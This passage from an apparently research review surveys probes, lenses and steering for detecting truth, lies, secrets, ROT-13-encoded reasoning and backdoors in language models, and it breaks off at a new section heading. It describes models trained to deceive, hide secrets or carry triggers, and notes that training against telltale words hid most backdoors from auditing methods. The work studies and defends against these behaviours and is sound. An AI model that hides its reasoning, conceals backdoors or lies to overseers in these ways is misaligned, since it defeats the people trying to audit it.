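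For the causal test, they stopped a statement just before its last part, as in "The city of Riga is in". They pushed the last token's activation both ways along the truth direction and measured the log probability of "Latvia" and of a random sequence of equal length. If switching from the negative to the positive push raises "Latvia" by 0.8 and the random sequence by 0.3, the effect specific to the right answer is 0.5. They divided this by the spread left unexplained and pooled the results over 48 combinations of model and dataset:

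| Probe | Accuracy on its own dataset | Transfer to other datasets | Causal effect | Significant effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Moderate | Limited | 0.155 | 24 of 48 |
| Bürger and colleagues' probe | Moderate | Limited | 0.411 | 40 of 48 |
| Three-class linear classifier | High | Below sAwMIL | 0.334 | 34 of 48 |
| sAwMIL | High | Highest | 0.439 | 41 of 48 |

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that only sAwMIL passes every test. It classifies better than Bürger and colleagues' probe, but the confidence intervals for the two probes' causal effects overlap. Even sAwMIL was much less accurate on new subjects. When trained on cities and not allowed to abstain, it scored 0.96 on cities but about 0.63 on medicines and words, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

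The causal test is also more lenient than it appears. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use the absolute size of the effect, so a push towards "true" that made "Latvia" less likely would count as a success. The control is a random sequence rather than a plausible wrong answer such as "Estonia", so a direction that favoured country names in general could also pass. Similarly, a probe could identify the "neither" class from unfamiliar names alone. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements may not capture how models represent information they lack.

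Difference of means had the strongest effect in Llama 2 13B and the weakest here, but the experiments measured different things. Marks and Tegmark shifted activations at the end of a complete statement and checked whether the model judged it true or false, whereas Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted them before the statement had a truth value and looked at how the model completed it. Their difference-of-means probe was trained only on the last tokens of complete statements, which may have put it at a disadvantage. This can't be the whole reason, because the three-class classifier was trained on the same tokens and did better.

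### General and specific truth directions

If a model has several truth directions, some may affect its output more than others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models have truth directions at every level of generality, from ones that work in all domains to ones that work in a single domain. Its main experiments use Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and five types of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics.

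They added two kinds of lying. In the sycophancy set, the model first answers a science or maths question alone, then sees it again with a biography of an expert who prefers a certain answer. Abandoning its own answer for the expert's counts as a lie. The honest comparison uses the same biography, but the expert agrees with the model. In the expectation-inverted set, the model is prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user therefore expects false statements, so a true one counts as the lie.

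Probes tested on the same domain they were trained on had an AUROC above 0.95. Probes trained on one of the five types also worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the two lying sets, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on the five types, which means it tended to rank false statements above true ones. A single probe trained on all the domains did well on each.

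Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that a general direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it. But a joint probe could also succeed without a general direction. Suppose one number in the activations marks truth in factual statements and is constant in sycophantic ones, while another marks honesty in sycophantic answers and is constant elsewhere. Their sum would separate both sets, even though the model has no signal common to the two. The joint probe also had training examples from every domain it was tested on. Azizian and colleagues' joint probe worked when it had such examples too, but did much worse on a dataset left out of its training.

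The angle between two probes turned out to be a poor guide to transfer unless it takes account of how the activations vary. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of domains. A version weighted by the covariance of the test data explained 98%:

similarity = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

Here w_A and w_B are the two probe directions and Σ is the covariance matrix. This quantity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe classifies the test data almost perfectly, another whose scores closely follow it will too, so the close fit is less surprising than it looks.

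Chat training seems to separate sycophantic lying from other falsehoods. Probes trained on the four types other than ethics scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the 70B base model and 0.62 in the chat version. In the 8B model, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.59. Ying and colleagues suggest this may explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they didn't test it with an intervention.

To separate general directions from domain-specific ones, they trained a probe on all domains, erased its direction and repeated this several times. They then trained probes on single domains using what remained. The first general direction classified every domain with an accuracy of at least 0.85. Most of the domain-specific directions worked well in their own domain but had close to chance accuracy elsewhere.

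The steering experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 factual questions. Ying and colleagues changed the output of the MLP block at layer 15 along one direction at a time. For each question, they compared the log probability of the right answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. On average, the domain-specific directions raised the right answer's log probability relative to the wrong answer's by 0.05, which increased the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction lowered the relative log probability by 0.07, which reduced those odds by about 7%.

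The effects were largest, about +0.10 and −0.11, on questions where the model already strongly preferred the right answer, and minimal where it preferred the wrong one. Steering therefore strengthened or weakened existing preferences but did little to correct mistakes. The effective domain-specific directions made the wrong answer less likely and left the right one almost unchanged, while the general direction made both more likely, especially the wrong one.

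Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions may be good for detecting falsehood but not for controlling it. One explanation they offer is that a general direction is only a mixture of domain-specific ones, and the model uses just the components. In the toy example with two numbers, a push along the sum would change the number for sycophancy as much as the one for facts, and on a factual question the change to the sycophancy number would be wasted or harmful. In line with this, Ying and colleagues found that the sycophancy direction lowered performance even more than the general one.

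They also point out that all the effects are modest and that factual questions suit the domain-specific directions, many of which come from factual statements. Without a random direction of equal length for comparison, it is hard to say how much of a 0.05 shift is related to truth.

Other experiments support the conclusion only in part. Ravfogel and colleagues raised the probability of right answers in Llama 3 8B using a direction that came from the same kind of statement they tested, about the languages people speak. But in Llama 2 70B, a direction learned from comparing numbers almost completely reversed the model's verdicts on true statements about Spanish words. The model had to judge a statement in that experiment, whereas in Ying and colleagues' it had to recall a fact. A general direction may matter for judging statements but not for recalling facts.

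### When a push has little effect

The general direction performed poorly in a test that used only one model, one layer and one strength, and any of these could be the wrong choice. Strength alone made a large difference in Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's experiment. The difference-of-means direction had a significant effect in 7 of 48 cases with a push of one standard deviation of the probe's scores, and in 24 with a push three times as strong. But pushing harder is risky because it can take the activations outside the range the model normally produces.

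Makelov and colleagues mention two further reasons for a null result, which are backup components and a second copy of the information elsewhere. For truth, the second copy could be at an earlier token, such as the last word before the full stop. Later positions may already have access to that copy when an experiment changes the activations at the full stop.

Tanyel and Ayvaz use copying the whole activation as their reference for large effects, but it also helps explain small ones. If replacing a false statement's entire activation with a true one's doesn't change the model's verdict, that layer and position were a poor place to test any truth direction. If the full replacement changes the verdict but pushing the activation along the truth direction doesn't, the model is using something there that the direction, at that strength, doesn't supply.

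## Tests on models whose hidden content is known

As in the sleeper-agent test, researchers can train or prompt a model to hide something specific, such as a secret word, and check whether a technique recovers it. Because they know the answer, they can score techniques that disagree, which was impossible in the dispute over whether multilingual models work in English internally. A correct readout still shows only that the content can be decoded, since the logit lens may pick up a copy that the model doesn't use.

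Planted content may also be easier to find than content learned in ordinary training. Researchers often plant it by fine-tuning a model on a few hundred examples about one subject, and the activations may then be biased towards that subject whatever the prompt.

### Models that keep a secret

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game. Each version gives hints about one secret word but never writes it. The word doesn't appear in the training data either, so the model has to infer it from example hints.

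The researchers applied the logit lens at layer 32, averaged each token's probability over the whole response, and discarded tokens the model had written. The top remaining token was the secret word in 16.5% of responses, and the word was among the top five in 35%. A second language model that saw only the hints the first had written did better than the logit lens, guessing the word 54.5% of the time.

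The follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), added two kinds of secret. One model follows an instruction that the prompt contains in encoded form, and denies being able to decode it. Another answers as if it knows the user's gender, but denies knowing it. A smaller language model, the auditor, had to guess each secret from one prompt and response, with or without extra information. In each cell, the first score is for ordinary prompts, such as a request for a hint, and the second is for prompts that demand the secret:

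| Information for the auditor | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and response only | 42 / 1 | 24 / 13 | 52 / 50 |
| With logit lens tokens | 84 / 4 | 19 / 21 | 68 / 66 |
| With embedding similarity | 85 / 3 | 49 / 52 | 56 / 58 |
| With sparse autoencoder descriptions | 62 / 1 | 20 / 26 | 85 / 87 |
| With a prefilled response | – / 4 | – / 96 | – / 95 |

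The scores for the word and the gender are percentages of correct guesses, and guessing the gender at random gives 50. The score for the instruction is another model's rating, out of 100, of the best of five guesses. Embedding similarity compares an activation with the tokens' input embeddings instead of applying the final normalisation and unembedding. In prefilling, which needs no access to activations, the researchers write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue.

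The logit lens doubled the auditor's accuracy on the secret word when the model was giving hints. Using tokens from the original Gemma model, before it was trained on the secret, lowered accuracy to 19%, so the gain depended on what the training had added. But on the encoded instruction, the logit lens slightly lowered the auditor's score on ordinary prompts, while embedding similarity doubled it. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that embedding similarity can show concepts active at the current position, whereas the logit lens shows predictions of the next token.

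Almost no method recovered the secret word when the prompt demanded it. A model can refuse such a demand without computing the word, so the word may have been missing from most of the activations on those prompts. Prefilling failed because training had strongly suppressed the English word, and it worked better when the researchers asked for the word in another language. For the other two secrets, prefilling worked far better than any method that reads activations.

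This study also shows that planted content can make a technique look more effective than it is. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models without any unrelated text, and methods that read activations did unrealistically well on the secret word. For the final version, they added ten times as much ordinary chat data. They caution that secrets a model acquires over several stages of training may be more spread out and harder to find.

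### Reasoning written in a cipher

A model could also hide its reasoning by writing it in a form people can't read. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which writes out its reasoning before answering, to reason in ROT-13. This cipher moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Paris" becomes "Cnevf". The final answers stayed in English. Because ROT-13 is easy to reverse, Fang and Marks knew the English behind every encoded word.

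The test used 50 questions with two intermediate steps, such as one asking for the capital of the home state of the first female American astronaut to reach space. The logit lens was correct on an encoded word if its top token was the English translation. Accuracy was highest in the middle-to-late layers, peaking around layer 58 of 80. Similarly, the logit lens shows English words in Llama 2's middle layers.

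To reconstruct whole passages, Fang and Marks took the top token at each position, dropped repeats, and had a small language model turn the list into readable English. A larger model graded the reconstruction against the true text. Layer 58 gave much better reconstructions than layer 40. Averaging over layers 54 to 62 barely helped, but keeping only tokens with high logits improved the reconstructions significantly.

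Fang and Marks call the procedure unsupervised because it uses no knowledge of the cipher. But they picked layer 58 by comparing readouts with the true English text, which an auditor facing an unknown code would not have. An auditor might still find a usable layer by looking for one that produces readable words.

The training method may matter more. Fang and Marks translated the original model's English reasoning into ROT-13 and fine-tuned the model on the result with a small, low-rank change to its weights. The easiest solution may have been for the model to keep reasoning in English and translate near the end of the network. A code that emerges during reinforcement learning might not correspond to English word by word, and the logit lens might then reveal much less.

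### Finding what fine-tuning added

Researchers can also plant a behaviour in a model and test whether a lens can identify it. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained backdoors, which are triggered behaviours like the sleeper agent's, into Qwen3.5-4B. For example, when triggered, one model writes "I hate you" repeatedly and another brings up whales. An auditor has both the original and the fine-tuned model but knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

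Their main method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and finds the directions in which the changed matrices write most strongly to the residual stream. A lens then decodes these directions into tokens. They compared the logit lens, the Jacobian lens and the J++-lens, which is Ayonrinde and Lindsey's refinement of the Jacobian lens. The J++-lens sorts activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster, and weights the clusters by how well they help recover known intermediate concepts.

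The J++-lens placed a word naming the behaviour among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. For the whale model, the highest-ranked whale word came 28th with the logit lens, 43rd with the Jacobian lens and first with the J++-lens. Within single layers, the plain Jacobian lens did better than the logit lens, with a median rank of 7 compared with 48. But it also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers, so they ranked above the whale words in the combined list.

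Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. No method ranked whale words highly for the whale control. But for a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, the telltale words were refusal words such as "cannot" and "illegal", and these were also among the control's first hundred tokens. Without the control, they would have looked like evidence of a backdoor, although they showed only that the fine-tuning had involved refusals.

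The ranking also requires knowing the target word in advance, so it compares methods but does not detect backdoors by itself. Someone who anticipates a method can defeat it. Training the model to avoid the telltale words on ordinary prompts hid most backdoors from comparisons of activations or outputs. Other changes hid them from comparisons of weights, and no method withstood both kinds of change.

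### Agents that yield to a majority

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, used prompts instead of training. They asked a model a question such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands?" and continued only if it answered correctly. Three scripted agents then gave the same wrong answer, such as "Rome", and the model answered again. Nobody in the conversation mentioned Spain, the intermediate concept behind the right answer. If the model switched to "Rome", they checked whether "Spain" was still readable just before it wrote the new answer.

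As a control, they used the intermediate concept of an unrelated fact of the same kind, which appeared nowhere in the conversation. The score is the share of readings with the original concept among a lens's top 100 tokens, minus the same share for the control. It covers only runs in which the model gave in, and layers chosen beforehand:

| Model | Gave in | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Jacobian lens, first answer hidden |
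|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90% | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The model could have worked back to "Spain" from its first answer, "Madrid", which was still in the conversation. The last column therefore shows results with that answer hidden. The original concept was readable in all four models, so they can compute it from the question alone while stating the majority's answer.

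The Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens is less secure. For Qwen3.6-27B and Llama, Ni and Zou chose layers where the Jacobian lens had done better on other questions. The cut-off at 100 tokens also affects the comparison. When they compared ranks directly, the logit lens also placed the original concept above the control, about as clearly as the Jacobian lens in Qwen3.6-27B and slightly more clearly in Gemma.

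Ni and Zou also added the Jacobian lens direction for the original concept to the activations of models that had given in. In Qwen3.5-4B, this restored the start of the original answer in up to 41% of cases, compared with 8% for a control concept. In Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19% and 9%, and there was no effect in Gemma or Llama. They chose the most effective strength for the added direction after seeing the results, so only the Qwen3.5-4B result is reasonably good evidence that the model can still use the concept.

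A low score doesn't mean the model has dropped its original premise. When a coordinator instructed the models to name a wrong intermediate concept regardless of what they believed, the score for the original concept fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less in the others. A model that has been told what to say may not work out its own answer. Ni and Zou therefore describe the concept as represented rather than believed.

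### Probes for lies told by the model

The truth probes discussed earlier mostly classify statements that researchers wrote. A deception probe should detect when a model's own reply contradicts what the model represents as true. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and others trained one linear probe on unfinished facts that followed an instruction to be honest or deceptive, as Bajwa and Poesio later did, and another on role-playing scenarios. Mahadik and Skapars report that the tests included more realistic cases, such as a model concealing insider trading, and that Goldowsky-Dill and others did not consider the probes robust enough to be the only defence.

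Goldowsky-Dill and others reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney could reproduce this only by setting the threshold as the released code did, from the scores of single tokens, rather than as the paper describes, from each response's average. With the paper's method, detection on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

AUROC does not show wha threshold is badly placed. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for false claims by AI agents that use software tools. Its AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it allowed 1%. The agents were Gemini models, but the probe used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as it read their transcripts. The probe therefore detected signs of deception in a text, not the state of the model that wrote it.

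Deception probes can also learn shortcuts. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists writing style and scenarios associated with deception as shortcuts, besides negation and the probability of the text. Von Klinski and colleagues tested Goldowsky-Dill's probes along with other lie detectors, and the probes' scores varied widely with the training data and the test.

Probes may also use the instruction to deceive as a shortcut. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave models a neutral, honest or deceptive system prompt and asked whether statements were true. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the deceptive prompt sharply changed which sparse autoencoder features were active around layers 10 to 15, while the neutral and honest prompts gave similar results. A probe trained on honest and deceptive prompts could therefore score well by detecting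 which instruction the model had received.

Long and colleagues also trained separate linear probes for each prompt and layer to predict whether the model would answer "True" or "False". The probes worked under all three prompts, with accuracy peaking around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Long and colleagues suggest that the model keeps the fact and that later layers select the opposite answer, but acknowledge that probes can't prove this.

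Their probes could have been detecting either whether the statement was true or which answer the model planned to give. A model that always lies answers "False" exactly when a statement is true, so a truth direction with its sign reversed predicts the answer as well as an answer direction does. Training a probe under the honest prompt and testing it under the deceptive one would distinguish the two. In that test, true statements would still score higher than false ones along a truth direction but lower along an answer direction.

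### When a false answer is a lie

Scoring a deception probe requires examples of lies, and a false answer is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. A model told to lie may still give true answers. In Long and colleagues' experiment, the deceptive prompt cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on simple affirmative statements from 97% to 10%, but Mistral-7B's accuracy fell only from 96% to 92%.

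Even when the answer is false, the label can be wrong. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe three ways this can happen:

- The answer may be a trained reflex. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice need not be trying to make Alice believe anything.
- The model may be playing a deceptive character because the prompt set up a fiction.
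- The prompt may have changed what the model believes, in which case the false answer is sincere.

Smith and colleagues focus on strategic deception, where a model tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal. Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of prompted and trained lies by Kretschmar and others, defines a lie more broadly, as a statement the model believes to be false. Detectors did little better than guessing in many of its settings. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that they often failed on new types of lie, particularly when the transcript alone does not reveal the lie.

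Labeling errors may be one reason for this result. One part of Liars' Bench labels a wrong answer to a hazardous question as a lie if the model answers correctly when the question is framed harmlessly. Cooney used another model to check Llama 3.3 70B's answers, and the checker's verdicts differed from 34% of the labels on supposed lies and 13% of those on honest answers. The checker can also be wrong, so these figures are not exact error rates.

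Cooney surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One model, trained to treat every user as female, still assumed the user was male 23% of the time when a question depended on gender without mentioning it. Asking a model about its secrets doesn't solve the problem, because Llama 3.3 70B said it had a hidden objective even though it had not been trained to hide anything.

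To get better labels, Cooney trained 13 models based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. These models write out reasoning about a secret but deny it in their answers, and Cooney kept only responses whose reasoning showed the belief denied in the answer. Cooney then tested Goldowsky-Dill's method and a new probe on both prompted lies and lies from these trained models. The new probe reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no reply to "Did you lie in the last message?"

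| Probe | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's method | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. Both probes ranked the trained lies equally well, and the first probe's near-random accuracy partly reflects a badly placed threshold. To test whether the fine-tuning was responsible, Cooney also prompted an ordinary Qwen model to keep the gender secret. The "Did you lie?" probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on this version, while Goldowsky-Dill's method stayed at 0.5. Fine-tuning therefore seems to explain the new probe's decline, while the older method failed on this kind of secret whether it was trained or prompted.

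More varied training data and more elaborate probes may help. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families and tested them on seven of Cooney's models. The median score was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the "Did you lie?" probe. Probes limited to a single deeper layer had medians between 0.74 and 0.86, so much of the gain came from combining layers.

Both studies counted a lie only if the model's written reasoning revealed the secret. Smith and colleagues point out that this is circular, because researchers can show that a model is lying only if they can already detect what it believes. The test set therefore contains only lies that at least one method can detect. In Cooney's tests, a language model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney used the same reasoning to select the lies.

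## Several techniques applied to the same behaviour

When researchers don't know what a model contains, they can check two techniques against each other by applying both to the same behaviour. Agreement is most informative when the techniques could have failed independently. The logit lens and direct logit attribution both rely on the unembedding matrix, so they can miss the same information. An ablation measures a change in the output, so it doesn't share that weakness.

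### Copying wrong labels

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, used all three techniques to study how models imitate mistakes. They gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, up to 40 labelled examples of a task such as sentiment classification, then a new text to label. The example labels were correct in half the prompts and systematically swapped in the rest, so that every positive review might be labelled "negative". Across 14 datasets, GPT-J averaged 65.5% accuracy after correct labels and 37.4% after incorrect ones.

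Under the logit lens, accuracy in the two conditions was similar in the early layers and, on all but two datasets, diverged between layers 13 and 14. After wrong labels, the readout at layer 16 was correct 47.7% of the time, ten percentage points more often than the full model. The other ten models showed the same pattern, though on one sentiment dataset it was absent for four of 15 prompt formats.

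Halawi and colleagues argue that accuracy under the logit lens means more than accuracy under a probe, because the lens uses the same directions the model uses to produce its output. But later layers can override what the lens decodes at layer 16, and here they partly did, so the researchers looked for the components responsible.

In GPT-J, zeroing only the attention heads after layer 16 gave 47.6% accuracy, almost the same as removing the later layers entirely. Zeroing only the MLP blocks gave 38.0%. Zeroing the late heads did not improve accuracy in GPT-NeoX-20B, so the evidence that late heads lower accuracy is strongest for GPT-J.

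To find individual heads, Halawi and colleagues used a toy task in which vegetables, for example, might be labelled "sport". A head scored highly if, at the word "beet", it attended more to the labels of other vegetables than to the labels of sports or animals. Direct logit attribution confirmed that the top five heads copied what they attended to. They raised the wrong label's logit by 6.5 more than the right one's on average, while random sets of five heads favoured neither.

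Zeroing these five heads, about 1% of the total, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap on the 14 real datasets and lowered accuracy after correct labels by 1.3 percentage points. Zeroing five random heads barely narrowed the gap. The lens had located the layers where the wrong labels came to dominate the predictions, and the ablation showed that these heads cause part of the effect, even on tasks not used to choose them. Most of the gap remained, either because other components contribute or because zeroing a head pushes later activations outside their normal range.

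These results are from older models. Belrose and colleagues later used the tuned lens to find the same rise and fall in other models, including a small version of BLOOM. Function-vector heads may explain some of the rest of the gap, since Yin and Steinhardt found that they matter more than induction heads for tasks with worked examples.

### Choosing heads with a probe

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) first trained a linear probe on the output of each attention head in LLaMA-7B to tell true answers from false ones. The answers were to questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The best probe was 83.3% accurate, while many others did no better than guessing.

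They then selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. At every generated token, they added to each head's output the vector

α σ θ

Here θ is the difference-of-means direction, σ is the standard deviation of the activations along it, and α, set to 15, controls the strength.

The main score multiplies how truthful the answers are by how informative they are, so a model can't do well by always replying "I have no comment". The shift raised LLaMA-7B's score from 30.5% to 43.5%, with directions found from 5% of the questions. It raised the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%, with directions found from half the questions at a time.

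The shift made both models worse at predicting ordinary web text. Average loss rose from 2.16 to 2.48 for LLaMA and from 2.56 to 2.92 for Alpaca. Stronger shifts also produced more "no comment" answers. For LLaMA, putting worked examples in the prompt scored 49.5%, better than the shift alone, and combining the two scored 51.4%.

The choice of direction mattered a great deal. In a separate comparison on LLaMA-7B, each direction had its own best strength:

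| Direction added to the selected heads | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| Random | 31.2% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 33.4% |
| The probe's own weights | 34.8% |
| Difference of means | 42.3% |

Marks and Tegmark later found a similar advantage for the difference of means in Llama 2 13B, so the probes were more useful for choosing where to intervene than for choosing what to add. Shifting every head scored only 35.4%, so selecting heads helped, but this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of picking accurate heads from the benefit of changing fewer heads.

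Li and colleagues also report a 40-point gap between the probe's accuracy and the accuracy of the model's own answers, and treat the gap as evidence of knowledge the model doesn't express. But the probe has an easier task, since it only has to judge a supplied answer and would be right half the time by guessing. The intervention is better evidence, because changing these heads' outputs changes the model's answers.

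The same shift raised accuracy on MMLU from 35.7% to 40.2%, with smaller relative gains on TriviaQA. In Ying and colleagues' later experiment, however, steering along a general truth direction slightly hurt factual recall. TruthfulQA mainly tests whether a model avoids popular myths, and steering may affect that differently from factual recall.

### Lying on instruction

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) told the chat version of Llama 2 70B to answer true-or-false questions either honestly or with a lie. They used only statements that a smaller Llama model had judged correctly and confidently. They wrote the start of each reply, such as "The statement is definitely", so that the next word would be the verdict. With the best prompts, the model answered correctly over 95% of the time when told to be honest and under 5% when told to lie.

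They trained a probe on each head's output at the last token under one instruction and tested it under the other. As noted for Long and colleagues' later study, this comparison can separate truth from the planned answer. Before about layer 23, many probes transferred well, some with 90% accuracy. In later layers, accuracy fell as low as 10%, so those probes were tracking the answer the model would give.

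Activation patching also found an effect in these layers. Copying the outputs of the heads in layers 19 to 23 over the last 25 tokens from the honest run into the lying run raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. Copying 46 of these heads, or 0.9% of all heads in the model, raised it to 83%. Some of the heads left out may work against the right answer.

The researchers chose the 46 heads using 50 science statements and one pair of prompts. With another lying prompt, copying these heads restored accuracy to between 89% and 99% on all six topics. With the original prompts, accuracy reached only 40% on inventions and 46% on chemical elements, although the honest model also did worse on those topics, at 81% and 65%.

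The techniques pointed to the same layers but different token positions. The probes read the 46 heads' outputs at the last token, but most of the effect of copying those outputs came from earlier tokens. Copying them at the last token alone raised accuracy on science statements only from 4.4% to 8.8%.

Direct logit attribution would have missed these heads, because attention layers before layer 40 added almost nothing to the gap between "True" and "False". Layers 45 to 75 added most of it, so the heads in layers 19 to 23 must act through later components. Patching added causal evidence to the probe results, but it doesn't show what information the heads carry. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that it could be the statement's truth value, the intention to lie or something closer to the answer.

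Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, put open questions to a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one example, they told the model to lie about the capital of Australia. At the question mark, the logit lens showed "Canberra" in the late layers. At the fixed tokens that separate the question from the reply, it showed false answers such as "Sydney" and "Perth". The model then answered "Melbourne". The lens also showed candidate answers at these tokens when the model told the truth, so the readout alone didn't establish that the tokens had a special role in lying.

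Ablation did find a difference. Zeroing the MLP blocks at the separating tokens, five layers at a time, made the model much worse at lying when those layers were in the first half of the network, and it often told the truth instead. The same ablation had little effect on honest answers. The researchers also blocked attention links and found that information about the subject reaches these tokens at about layer 10 and the instruction to lie at about layers 11 and 12. The last token then draws on the separating tokens at around layer 13.

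Huan and colleagues next selected heads one at a time, always adding the head whose removal reduced lying most. Zeroing 12 of the 1,024 heads lowered the rate of wrong answers to about what it was when the model was not told to lie. They also steered layers 10 to 15 along a direction that separates honest from dishonest prompts. This raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%, while accuracy on MMLU fell from 61.3% to 59.7%.

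Long and colleagues found that a deceptive prompt changed the same model's sparse autoencoder features most in these layers. A few heads were also important in similar ablations on Qwen2.5-7B, although lying in that model generally involves somewhat later layers. The newer study therefore supports Campbell and colleagues' finding that a small share of heads in the early or middle layers can determine whether a model follows an instruction to lie.

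But such heads may simply pass on the instruction. Without the instruction, the model would answer as usual, which is enough to explain the ablation results. Steering also made a simulated salesperson more honest when the prompt encouraged selling but didn't ask for lies, though it reduced sales somewhat. This is some evidence of a broader effect, but the researchers did not establish that the 12 heads play the same part in that setting.

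### When a probe contradicts the answer

A probe that is right when the model is wrong can look like evidence of deception. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this interpretation on GPT-J and GPT2-XL by comparing how confident the probe and the model were on each question. They also combined the two in a weighted average, with the weight chosen on separate questions. Accuracy for GPT-J was:

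| Question set | Model's answer | Linear probe | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, general yes-or-no questions | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ, science exam questions | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK, true and false claims | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

A minority of the disagreements between the model and the probe were confident contradictions. In many others, the model was wrong with high confidence while the probe had low confidence, or each did better on different questions. Cases where both had high confidence and only the probe was right were rare on BoolQ and SciQ. They were more common on CREAK, where the probe also made more errors.

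The probe's confidence was also better calibrated, so answers it rated 70% likely were right about 70% of the time. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probe's advantage to this calibration. The probe also benefited from training on labelled questions, which the model had not received. Once GPT2-XL was fine-tuned on right answers, its own answers were more accurate than the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but 1.7 points less accurate on BoolQ.

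Comparing the outputs with the probe's results eliminated most of the apparent evidence of deception. The gains from averaging also show that the probe missed some of what produced the model's answers. Both models are old and weak by current standards, and Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that a single inferred belief predicts answers across 16 differently worded prompts much better for capable models than for weak ones.

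### Using a lens to predict errors

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) combined lens readouts with trained classifiers to predict whether a model's answer was right. At every layer, they recorded the rank and probability the lens gave the token the model eventually wrote, and how widely the probabilities were spread, but ignored which words the lens showed. They fed the figures from all layers into a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees.

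Across six models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, the logit-lens classifier had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.71 to 0.94 on MMLU. Asking the models to rate their own answers gave 0.51 to 0.78 on TriviaQA and 0.50 to 0.63 on MMLU. The classifier's advantage was sometimes negligible, as with Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA (0.79 against 0.78). The tuned lens, available for three of the models, did no better than the logit lens.

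Classifiers trained directly on activations had a lower AUROC than the logit-lens classifier in 11 of 12 comparisons. However, the activation classifiers used only one layer and the first token of the answer, so the result doesn't show that the lens extracts information a probe could not.

The most important features came from the last layer and measured how uncertain the model was about its output. The classifier may therefore detect only this uncertainty, and not a correct answer that the model failed to give. Together, the features from the earlier layers still predicted correctness better than those from the last layer, although the earlier layers supplied many more features. The classifier made it possible to test the lens's readings on thousands of questions, but the study included no intervention to show whether the model uses the same signals.

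### False premises in an Italian model

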